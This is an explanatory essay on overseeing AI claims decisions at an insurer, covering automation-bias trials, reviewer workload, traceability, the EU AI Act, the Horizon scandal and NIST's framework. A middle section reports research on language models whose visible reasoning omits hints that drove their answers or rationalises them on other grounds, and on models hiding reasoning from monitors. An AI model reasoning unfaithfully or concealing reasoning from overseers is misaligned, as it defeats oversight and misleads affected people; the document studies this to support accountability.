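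Most of the experiments tested older kinds of AI, and the results varied widely, but more recent work with doctors suggests the same. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but did not clearly beat the AI working alone. As models become more accurate than the people who check them, reviewers who can overrule them freely may lower average accuracy. An insurer might still want a reviewer to stop the rare wrongful refusal of a fire claim, but that reviewer would need to intervene seldom and in the right cases.

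Reviewers can't see some faults because they don't appear in any single output. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Some recommendations came from a system designed to be fair, others from a discriminatory one. The participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whichever system it came from. Adjusters who read recommendations one at a time would likewise miss any unequal treatment of badly spelled letters, but paired tests can show it.

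### Whether fluent reasons hide errors

Version B supplies reasons with every recommendation, and an adjuster may find them useful or be misled by them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more fluent and plausible. This suggests that plausible reasons could also make errors harder for adjusters to spot, but the more fluent answers in the study may also have contained subtler errors.

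Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, varied the reasons and kept the answers the same. They asked 125 high school graduates, in five groups of 25, to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics questions that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. These are three of the groups:

| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
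|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures support a weaker claim. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2 to 58.0 per cent amounts to about four judgements and could easily be chance. Acceptance of right answers rose by much more, and overall accuracy rose from 53.8 to 58.3 per cent. Explanations that show both sides look promising but need a larger trial.

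The kind of task also seems to matter. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people ten problems with AI answers, four of which were wrong, and counted how often they rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. On visual puzzles, people who saw a language model's reasons did this 16.2 per cent of the time, the lowest share of any group, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. On logic questions from the US law school admission test, they did it 47.5 per cent of the time, against 27.5 per cent for people who saw only the answer. This is probably because readers can check a verbal argument against the text of a question more easily than they can check a description of shapes. Even the group with the best support left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

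A claims recommendation is closer to the logic questions. If Version B writes that the claimant left the shed unlocked, the adjuster can check the letter. But *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing steps were the hardest flaws to detect in a model's reasoning, and that readers who missed a flaw trusted the model almost as much as if there had been none. Suppose Version B correctly quotes the care clause and the claimant's words about the door, but leaves out that the lock had broken that morning. Every sentence in the recommendation is true, and the adjuster will find the fault only if she reads the letter herself. Links to the source may help, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people open them.

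### The reviewers' workload

Suppose a larger insurer's desk makes 2,000 recommendations a day and 5 per cent of them, or 100, are wrong. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, 40 wrong recommendations still reach claimants every day. At three minutes per recommendation, the review takes 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 13 people. Three minutes is short, since an adjuster in the earlier examples needed twenty minutes to grade a recommendation. At that rate, the review would take 667 hours a day.

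Reviewers make errors of their own. If they wrongly overturn 2 per cent of the 1,900 sound recommendations, they add 38 bad decisions to the 40 they missed, and all that work has reduced the daily total only from 100 to 78. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers catch and put right, and f the share of sound recommendations that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

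c × e > f × (1 − e)

With e at 5 per cent and c at 60 per cent, f has to stay below about 3.2 per cent. If a better model brings e down to 1 per cent, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent. A reviewer who helped with last year's model can therefore make this year's results worse.

The insurer could instead concentrate on the claims where an error would do most harm. Suppose it can pick out 300 risky claims a day, such as house fires and large refusals, and these contain half of the 100 errors. Reviewers spend twelve minutes on each and catch 80 per cent of the errors. They also check 100 of the other 1,700 claims at random, with the same care, to find out what is going wrong there.

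| | Every claim, 3 minutes each | 300 risky claims and 100 random ones, 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a day | 100 | 80 |
| Errors missed in risky claims | 20 | 10 |
| Errors missed in other claims | 20 | About 48 |
| All errors missed | 40 | About 58 |

If we leave spoiled decisions aside, the second plan lets more errors through but halves the serious ones and takes 20 fewer hours. It does less harm if an error on a risky claim is at least about three times as bad as an error on an ordinary one. That seems safe to assume when the risky claim is for a burnt house and the ordinary one is for a bicycle.

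The plan makes two other assumptions that the insurer would have to test. One is that reviewers catch more errors when they have more time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made the consequences of automation bias worse but did not make it more frequent. If the catch rate stayed at 60 per cent, the second plan would miss as many risky errors as the first. The other assumption is that the insurer can tell which claims are risky before anyone has read them. Systems with similar accuracy can need quite different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

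### Green and Elish on misplaced responsibility

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that because officials can still point to the human overseer as a safeguard, they adopt faulty or controversial systems that they might otherwise have had to reject, and agencies and vendors can more easily avoid responsibility for the results. He later pointed out that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

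The insurer's board could make this mistake. It might refuse to let a system with a 5 per cent error rate work unsupervised, but approve the same system because adjusters check every letter. Claimants would then face an error rate of 2 per cent if the adjusters catch 60 per cent of errors, or 4 per cent if they catch 20 per cent. Unless the board has measured how many errors the adjusters catch, it doesn't know which error rate it has approved.

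Green's first step is too strong if it means that reviewers catch nothing, since the physicians in the citation study kept most of their right answers. His second step is weaker where an agency would have bought the system anyway, because a reviewer who catches some errors is then an improvement. The argument is strongest where the promise of review is what gets a system approved. Green proposes making institutions responsible. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and the public would then have a say before adoption. A private insurer has no equivalent public process, but it could easily adopt the evidence requirement.

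The reviewer may also end up taking the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but notes that the control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored persistent trouble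 with the filters that started the accident. She makes a similar case about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, a highly automated Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard.

An adjuster who approves a letter every three minutes approves about 150 a day. At the rates above, seven or eight of those are wrong and she misses three, which adds up to about 660 wrong letters approved over 220 working days. If a newspaper reports on one of them, the insurer can truthfully say that a qualified employee reviewed and approved it. Whoever set the three-minute pace probably won't be named. Legal responsibility is a separate matter, but internal investigators can at least ask how much time and information the adjuster had.

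### Improving the review

Reviewers could reach their own decision before they see the machine's recommendation, because an adjuster who has already read Version B's reasons is more likely to repeat its errors. A second opinion is most valuable when it is wrong on different cases from the first, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues for doctors and language models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which combining people with AI gave better results than either alone, because they made different kinds of error.

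Writing down an answer first is only a partial remedy. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all did so, and most still gave up a right answer when the assistant's wrong one seemed well supported. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites research in which measures that force people to think first reduced over-reliance without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Answering first also takes as long as doing the job without AI, so the insurer would probably reserve it for the risky claims. The written answers would also show how often adjusters switch to Version B's view and how often they are right to.

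Planted errors can measure the catch rate of both human reviewers and AI graders, provided someone removes any missed errors before letters go out. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. The planted errors should include omissions and misapplied clauses, because reviewers who catch every absurd payment may still miss those. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong.

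*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a newer trial of a warning signal, in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases and, unlike in the Qazi trial, both groups received the flawed advice. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating, shown with a coloured traffic light, that averaged the verdicts of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot show which part of the signal helped. A green light on a wrong recommendation might do as much damage as a misleading citation, so the insurer would need to know how often its graders make the same mistakes as Version B.

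None of this helps a reviewer whose job makes it hard to say no. If approving takes one click and refusing takes twenty minutes of paperwork, an adjuster whose manager counts letters per hour has a good reason to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists authority among its principles of oversight, and explains it as the ability to override the system without such a measure damaging the reviewer's career.

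### Article 14 and NIST's open questions

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for screening job applicants. Household claims are probably outside it. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

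- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. An independent online edition of *Article 14* gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

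Article 14 covers authority and information well, but it does not set a required catch rate or a minimum time per case. Its remedy for automation bias is awareness, but the physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training that should have made them aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty of awareness would be difficult to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many letters an adjuster has to approve in a morning.

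In its voluntary framework, NIST acknowledges more of what is still unknown. It notes in Appendix C that some systems, such as models that improve video compression, may need no human oversight, and that combining people with AI can either improve decisions or amplify human bias. It says that the degree to which people are "empowered and incentivized to challenge AI system output" needs further study, and suggests that organisations might collect data on how often, and why, people overrule AI systems in real use. The trials since then have measured what people do with prepared cases, mostly over an hour or so, which leaves much of this unanswered.

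An override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. At the desk with 2,000 recommendations a day, reviewers who stopped 60 of the 100 errors and rejected nothing else would have an override rate of 3 per cent. Reviewers who rejected 60 recommendations at random would have the same rate but stop only about three errors. A falling rate could mean that Version B has improved or that the adjusters have stopped reading. The insurer can tell which by planting errors, or by having a senior adjuster re-examine a mix of accepted and overruled recommendations without knowing which are which. The reasons adjusters give for overrides are also useful. If they write "never asked about the lock" forty times in a month, the insurer should change the prompt.

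## Reconstructing and explaining a single output

A claimant who disputes a refusal wants to know how the insurer reached its decision on her claim, and an override rate doesn't show this because it summarises thousands of recommendations. To answer her, the insurer needs traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct from records how an output was produced.

Suppose Version A, the rule engine, refuses a claim for a burst pipe. An investigator runs the stored claim through the release that was live that day and gets the same refusal. The log shows which condition failed: the policy lapsed on 3 March and the pipe burst on the 5th. If the claimant proves she renewed on the 1st, the insurer corrects the date and pays her.

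Now suppose Version B, the language model, refuses the claim for the stolen bicycle. The investigator runs the same letter through the same version and gets a recommendation to pay. Random sampling and server load can both change the output. She runs the letter 100 times and gets 60 refusals. She now knows that the refusal was not a fluke and that another run could easily have recommended payment, but she doesn't know why this run refused. An insurer that runs its own model with repeatable calculations could reproduce the refusal word for word. She could then inspect the billions of additions and multiplications behind it, but she would find no line of code in which somebody wrote that an unlocked shed means a lack of care.

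### What to record

A dispute may start after the supplier has retired the model, when nobody can rerun it. The insurer therefore has to save a record at the time of each recommendation. The record needs more than version numbers, because "guidance, May edition" doesn't show which paragraphs the search software fetched for this claim.

| What to save | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
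| The letter and policy data, exactly as the model received them | Whether the software swapped a date or lost a page | Which of the facts mattered |
| The full prompt, with every retrieved passage | Whether the model had the right clause | Whether the clause affected the answer |
| The model's dated version, the settings and any seed | Which system to replay | What the supplier changed on its servers |
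| Each tool call and its result | Whether the model opened the policy | Why it looked up one thing and not another |
| The output, and any reasoning the supplier provides | Which reasons the model gave | Whether those reasons produced the answer |
| The reviewer's name, decision, edits and time spent | Who approved the refusal, and how quickly | Whether she read the letter with care |

This is enough to find many ordinary faults. If the model received the wrong date of loss, the investigator can see that in the first row without understanding how the model works.

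However, the reasoning may be missing. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogued vendors' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. A summary helps, but another model may have written it, and it can omit the detail the investigator is looking for.

### Justifications and causes

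A justification gives grounds on which a refusal would be acceptable, such as a policy clause and a fact that makes the clause apply. A causal explanation identifies what led the system to refuse. If that had been different, the result would have changed. In Version A, the lapse of the policy is both the justification and the causal explanation, because it entitled the insurer to refuse and caused the program to do so.

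The reasons Version B gives can differ from what caused its recommendation. Suppose the letter about the bicycle is full of spelling mistakes. Version B writes that the claimant failed to take reasonable care because she left the shed unlocked, and an experienced adjuster might well agree. But perhaps Version B would have recommended payment if she had spelled everything correctly. Checking the justification wouldn't reveal this, because there are decent reasons for either answer. The more judgement a case requires, therefore, the less a good justification shows that the claimant was treated fairly.

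The investigator can look for the cause by experiment. She corrects the spelling, changes nothing else, and runs the new letter 100 times. The original letter led to 60 refusals and the corrected one leads to 30, a difference far too large to put down to chance. So spelling affects how Version B treats this letter. It doesn't follow that spelling caused the refusal the claimant received, because some runs would have refused either way. But those runs can account for at most 30 of the 60 refusals, so the probability that spelling made the difference in her case is at least

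(0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5

and could be anything up to 1. With Version A, the same kind of test gives a plain yes or no.

She still has to suspect an influence before she can test for it. If she tries twenty changes that have no effect, she should expect about one to look significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

### Whether models mention what influenced them

Much of this work would be unnecessary if a model's written reasoning reliably described what influenced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines reasoning as faithful to the extent that its stated steps match those the model actually uses. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that superficial cues in a prompt could determine a model's answer, which the model then rationalised on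 other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the models could still reach the right answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the first approach to models that reason at length before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. Where the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a more detailed account isn't necessarily more faithful.

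At rates like these, a factor's absence from the reasoning is only weak evidence that it had no influence. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance that spelling influenced the refusal at 20 per cent, and that the model would mention spelling a quarter of the time if it had and never if it hadn't. If the reasoning doesn't mention spelling, the chance falls only to about 16 per cent. A remark about the claimant's poor spelling would be much stronger evidence that spelling did influence the refusal.

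Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. The insurer could ask in some runs whether the claimant took reasonable care and in others whether she failed to, and see how often the model answers yes to both. Models that reason at length did better in the study but were "still not entirely faithful".

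*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this research and cites a finding that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output. If so, the reasoning, which the supplier may be withholding, is a better guide to the cause of a refusal than the refusal letter. The paper also cites work showing that models can appear faithful while omitting key factors. This varies sharply between model families, so an insurer can't assume that findings about one supplier's model apply to another's.

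Findings from late 2026 suggest that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models are solving more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A supplier could therefore weaken this evidence simply by building a better model.

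The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier report from the institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and considers how investigations after an incident may also become harder. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitoring into a chain of five conditions, including that the monitor recognises harm when it reads about it, and proposes an indicator for each to show where the chain first broke. An insurer could reasonably ask its supplier for figures for these indicators before relying on logged reasoning in a dispute.

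### People's accounts of their own reasons

Human adjusters don't always know why they made a decision either. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it. The design resembles Anthropic's in that the researchers knew of an influence and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Similarly, an adjuster may sincerely cite the unlocked shed as her reason for refusing the bicycle claim when her irritation at the spelling influenced the decision.

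Demanding a true causal account from Version B would therefore hold it to a standard that adjusters don't meet. Insurers hold adjusters to account by asking for reasons that fit the file and the policy, reversing the decision if the reasons turn out to be wrong, and looking for patterns across many cases. These methods also work for Version B. If its letter relies on an unlocked shed and the file shows that the lock broke that morning, the insurer should reconsider the refusal, whatever caused Version B to refuse.

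A manager can, however, ask an adjuster about something her note leaves out, and she may remember. If the manager asks Version B why it refused, it generates a new text, usually based only on the old one. An adjuster can also commit to treating the next claim involving an unlocked shed the same way, whereas a reason Version B gives in one letter has no effect on the next unless someone adds it to the prompt. But the insurer can give Version B the same letter 200 times overnight, with the spelling corrected in half of the copies. An adjuster would notice the repetition, so the insurer can investigate the causes of a model's decisions more thoroughly than the causes of a person's.

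The insurer also needs someone to adopt the reasons in the letter. Once an adjuster has checked them against the file, the insurer can defend them as its own grounds for refusing, and it matters less whether they describe the model's calculation. The insurer still needs paired tests to detect unequal treatment.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

The leading European case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's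 Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used, and how (*Automated credit assessment*, the Court's 2025 press release). It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

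The word "actually" makes the requirement hard to meet with Version B. The insurer can list the personal data in the prompt, and it can rerun the letter with one fact changed, which is close to what the Court suggested. But if it presents the reasons the model gives as the principles actually applied, the hint experiments give good grounds to doubt that claim. The ruling concerned a credit assessment and does not settle what would be enough for a language model. It also concerns automated decisions, so an insurer might argue that it does not apply where an adjuster really decides.

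*Article 12* of the AI Act also requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must cover the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the act gives no specific guidance on what data other high-risk systems should record. A provider could therefore try to argue that a log without the retrieved passages complies.

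Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the high-risk uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The wording seems to require something closer to a justification than a causal explanation, because the main elements of a decision need not include everything that influenced the system's output. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the Commission to read the right more broadly. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues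 that an explanation should let people recognise infringements such as ineffective human oversight, and that companies should provide one without waiting for a request.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 12 to the same dates as Article 14, which for Annex III systems means 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which therefore seems to have applied since the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that date as unchanged. But the regulation did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027. For most systems already on the market by then, the act's high-risk rules will apply only if the design later changes significantly.

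The bicycle claimant may get nothing from either article. The law firm William Fry reports that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems used only for claims management from the high-risk insurance category, which covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. She would then have to rely on the GDPR, if the decision was automated, or on the usual ways of disputing an insurance claim.

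### The Horizon convictions

Decisions by conventional software are easier to trace, but only if somebody with access traces them. In 1999 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, a conventional accounting system, in branches run by sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster. Mayer Brown (2025) says there were reportedly more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* gives a figure of over 700 for 2000 to 2015. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create such shortfalls, and an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

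A change in the law of evidence had made the prosecutions easier. Before 2000, the prosecution in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly. Courts now presume that it was, unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Solicitors Journal, the Post Office argued for the change in 1999 and began prosecuting on Horizon evidence in the year it took effect.

EWI, a body for expert witnesses, explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption that software was working correctly by showing that it may not have been, and the side relying on the software then has to prove that it was. But a sub-postmaster who blamed Horizon needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu, the supplier, held the technical records. An investigator with those records and the code could in principle have traced a shortfall to its source, but that did not help defendants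 who had neither. Repeating the calculation is also a poor check on deterministic software, because the same fault will produce the same wrong figure and make it look more reliable.

In January 2025 the government asked for views on reform in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The government wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for IT, called the presumption "increasingly unfit" in its response. Probable Futures, an academic project, argued that developers and prosecutors should have to prove a system is reliable, and that prosecutors should acknowledge the errors of probabilistic technology as evidence that can clear a defendant. In September 2026, the ministry's page still listed the call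 for evidence as closed, with no outcome, and the presumption appears to remain in force.

The presumption that a computer was working fits Version B even less well than it fitted Horizon. Version B can operate exactly as its developers intended and still recommend refusal on 60 runs and payment on 40. If an insurer used such a system's output in court to accuse a claimant of fraud, the presumption would be almost no help in deciding whether the accusation was true. The court would need to know how often the system is wrong about similar claims, and the claimant's expert would need the record and the means to run her letter again.

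## How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework assigns responsibility

When Version A wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer can find out who wrote and approved the faulty rule. Version B has no such rule, so people at the insurer can be responsible for its refusal of the bicycle claim only because of other decisions they made, such as buying the model, accepting its failure rate or giving adjusters three minutes per letter. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is largely a list of such decisions.

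Congress called for the voluntary framework in a 2020 law. More than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page.

The core of the framework is a list of 72 short statements, each describing a result that an organisation should achieve. NIST sorts them into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, roles and culture across the whole organisation.
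- Map establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and whether AI suits the job.
- Measure covers testing and tracking the risks.
- Manage covers what to do about them, including whether to launch a system or switch it off.

The label GOVERN 2.3 refers to the third statement in the second group under Govern. NIST expects most users to start with Govern and go on to Map, but it allows any order. It also warns that the statements are not a checklist, and an organisation may choose only some of them.

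### The people involved

NIST uses the OECD's term "AI actor" for anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system. Appendix A of the framework groups these actors by task. Designers set the system's purpose and requirements and collect data. Developers build and train the model. Deployment staff pilot the system, check that it works with older software and make sure it complies with regulations. Operators run it and regularly assess its output and effects. For the claims desk, the supplier would do most of the development, and the insurer's staff would write the prompt, connect the policy database and launch the desk.

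Testing takes place at all these stages. NIST recommends that the people who verify and validate a model should not be the ones who build or use it, so the developer who tuned Version B's prompt should not also sign off its release test. The appendix has separate entries for human factors specialists, experts in the field (here, experienced adjusters), people who assess the system's impact, and procurement staff with the authority to buy it. Managers, senior leaders and the board are responsible for governance and oversight. NIST also lists third parties such as the supplier, end users such as the adjuster who reads the recommendations, and affected people such as the claimant, who may never use the system.

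These groups overlap. NIST lists end users among the people who carry out deployment, and it lists people who interpret a system's output among those who monitor it. An adjuster who approves Version B's letters therefore belongs to three groups. This describes her job fairly, but it doesn't establish how much responsibility she should bear for a wrong refusal.

NIST also holds that all actors share responsibility for making a system trustworthy and fit for its purpose, and that they must decide together whether AI is the right tool. Sharing responsibility makes sense because a developer often doesn't know how customers will use its model, and a customer may not know how the developer tested it, so neither can manage the risk alone. But each party can easily leave a shared duty to the others, so whether this approach works depends on the framework's more specific provisions.

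### Provisions that bear on a wrong output

GOVERN 2 assigns responsibility most directly. It calls for clear, documented roles (2.1), training for staff and partners (2.2), and executive leadership that "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" in developing and deploying AI (2.3). This last is the only one of the 72 statements in which a named group takes responsibility. NIST wrote most of the others in the passive voice, with processes that "are defined, assessed, and documented", so the insurer has to decide who does each task. GOVERN 2.3 also covers decisions about risks, not individual outputs. An executive who accepts a failure rate of 8 per cent is responsible for accepting that rate, though she did not decide to refuse the bicycle claim.

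Two provisions deal with human review. GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that distinguish people's roles in "human-AI configurations" (ways of dividing work between people and a system). MAP 3.5 calls for organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. Assessment matters most here. An insurer can define and document a process by writing "an adjuster reviews every letter", but assessing it would require measuring how many planted errors the adjusters catch, and NIST sets no minimum for that.

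MAP 2.2 and MANAGE 1.4 are about warnings. Under MAP 2.2, an organisation documents the limits of a system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output. Under MANAGE 1.4, it documents the residual risk (what remains after mitigation) to the organisations that acquire the system and to its end users. The supplier would warn the insurer that the model sometimes misjudges ambiguous facts, and the insurer would warn its adjusters that Version B is unreliable about sheds. MANAGE 1.4 does not cover the claimant, although NIST does include affected communities among those to tell about incidents and errors. Documenting a weakness can also help the supplier, which can then point out that the insurer knew about it and launched the desk anyway.

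GOVERN 6 covers third parties. The insurer should have policies for risks from suppliers (6.1) and a contingency plan, such as handing the work back to adjusters, for failures in any third-party system it considers high-risk (6.2).

MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both. Under MEASURE 3.3, users and affected communities should be able to report problems and appeal outcomes, and the organisation should include the results in its evaluation of the system. Many companies have a complaints team, but fewer may connect it to their testing. If the team overturns the bicycle refusal, the insurer should count that refusal as a failure when it next calculates Version B's failure rate.

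Under MANAGE 2.4, an organisation assigns responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that doesn't perform as intended. MANAGE 4.1 calls for a plan to monitor the system after launch that includes appeals, overrides, incident response, recovery and change management.

The insurer could fill in the names like this:

| Task | Responsible party | Evidence to keep | What stays unassigned |
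|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the launch (GOVERN 2.3) | The executive in charge of claims | Signed decision, with the failure rate she accepted | Who answers for one wrong refusal within that rate |
| Document limits and remaining risks (MAP 2.2, MANAGE 1.4) | The supplier for the model, the insurer for the desk | The supplier's documentation, the insurer's own tests | Who answers for a weakness that neither found |
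| Organise human review (GOVERN 3.2, MAP 3.5) | The claims manager | Time allowed per letter, share of planted errors caught | The lowest acceptable catch rate |
| Assess the desk independently (MEASURE 1.3) | Staff who did not build it | Their report and management's reply | Who decides if the assessors object |
| Prepare for supplier failures (GOVERN 6) | Procurement and operations | Contract, update notices, results of retests | Who pays for claims decided wrongly |
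| Handle appeals (MEASURE 3.3, MANAGE 4.1) | The complaints team | Each outcome, with the desk's version number | The deadline and the remedy |
| Suspend the desk (MANAGE 2.4) | A named duty manager | Log of suspensions and practice drills | The failure rate that triggers a suspension |

The insurer can settle several items in the last column itself, such as the catch rate and the trigger for a suspension, but others depend on a contract or the law. Most of the table also applies to Version A, which needs an owner, a complaints procedure and an off switch too. The first row differs because with Version B the executive accepts in advance that some refusals will be wrong, but doesn't know which ones.

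### What the Generative AI Profile adds

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, from help with building weapons to copyright infringement. It also suggests actions under some of the framework's statements. Three of the risks matter most for judgement-like outputs.

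The first is confabulation, the profile's term for hallucination. It also covers output that contradicts the model's earlier text or departs from the prompt. NIST describes this as a natural result of how generative models work, because they produce text that resembles their training data, whether or not that text is true. It also warns that a model can invent the logic or citations it uses to justify an answer, which may lead people to trust the answer even more. Version B, for example, might justify its refusal by citing a clause on garden sheds that isn't in the policy.

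For confabulation, NIST suggests comparing outputs with known facts, and checking sources and citations both before launch and during use. These checks easily catch an invented clause. But suppose Version B cites the real care clause, describes the shed accurately and refuses a claim that most adjusters would have paid. It has confabulated nothing, and there is no established fact to compare the refusal with, so the checks don't catch a poor judgement based on true statements.

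NIST covers over-reliance under "human-AI configuration". It notes that people may rely on generative AI too much as it becomes more reliable, and that experts may also avoid it needlessly. It suggests involving end users in trials, tracking how people and the system perform together, and testing people's proficiency separately from the model. Separate tests matter because a score of 95 per cent for Version B alone would not show whether the insurer's adjusters can spot the other 5 per cent.

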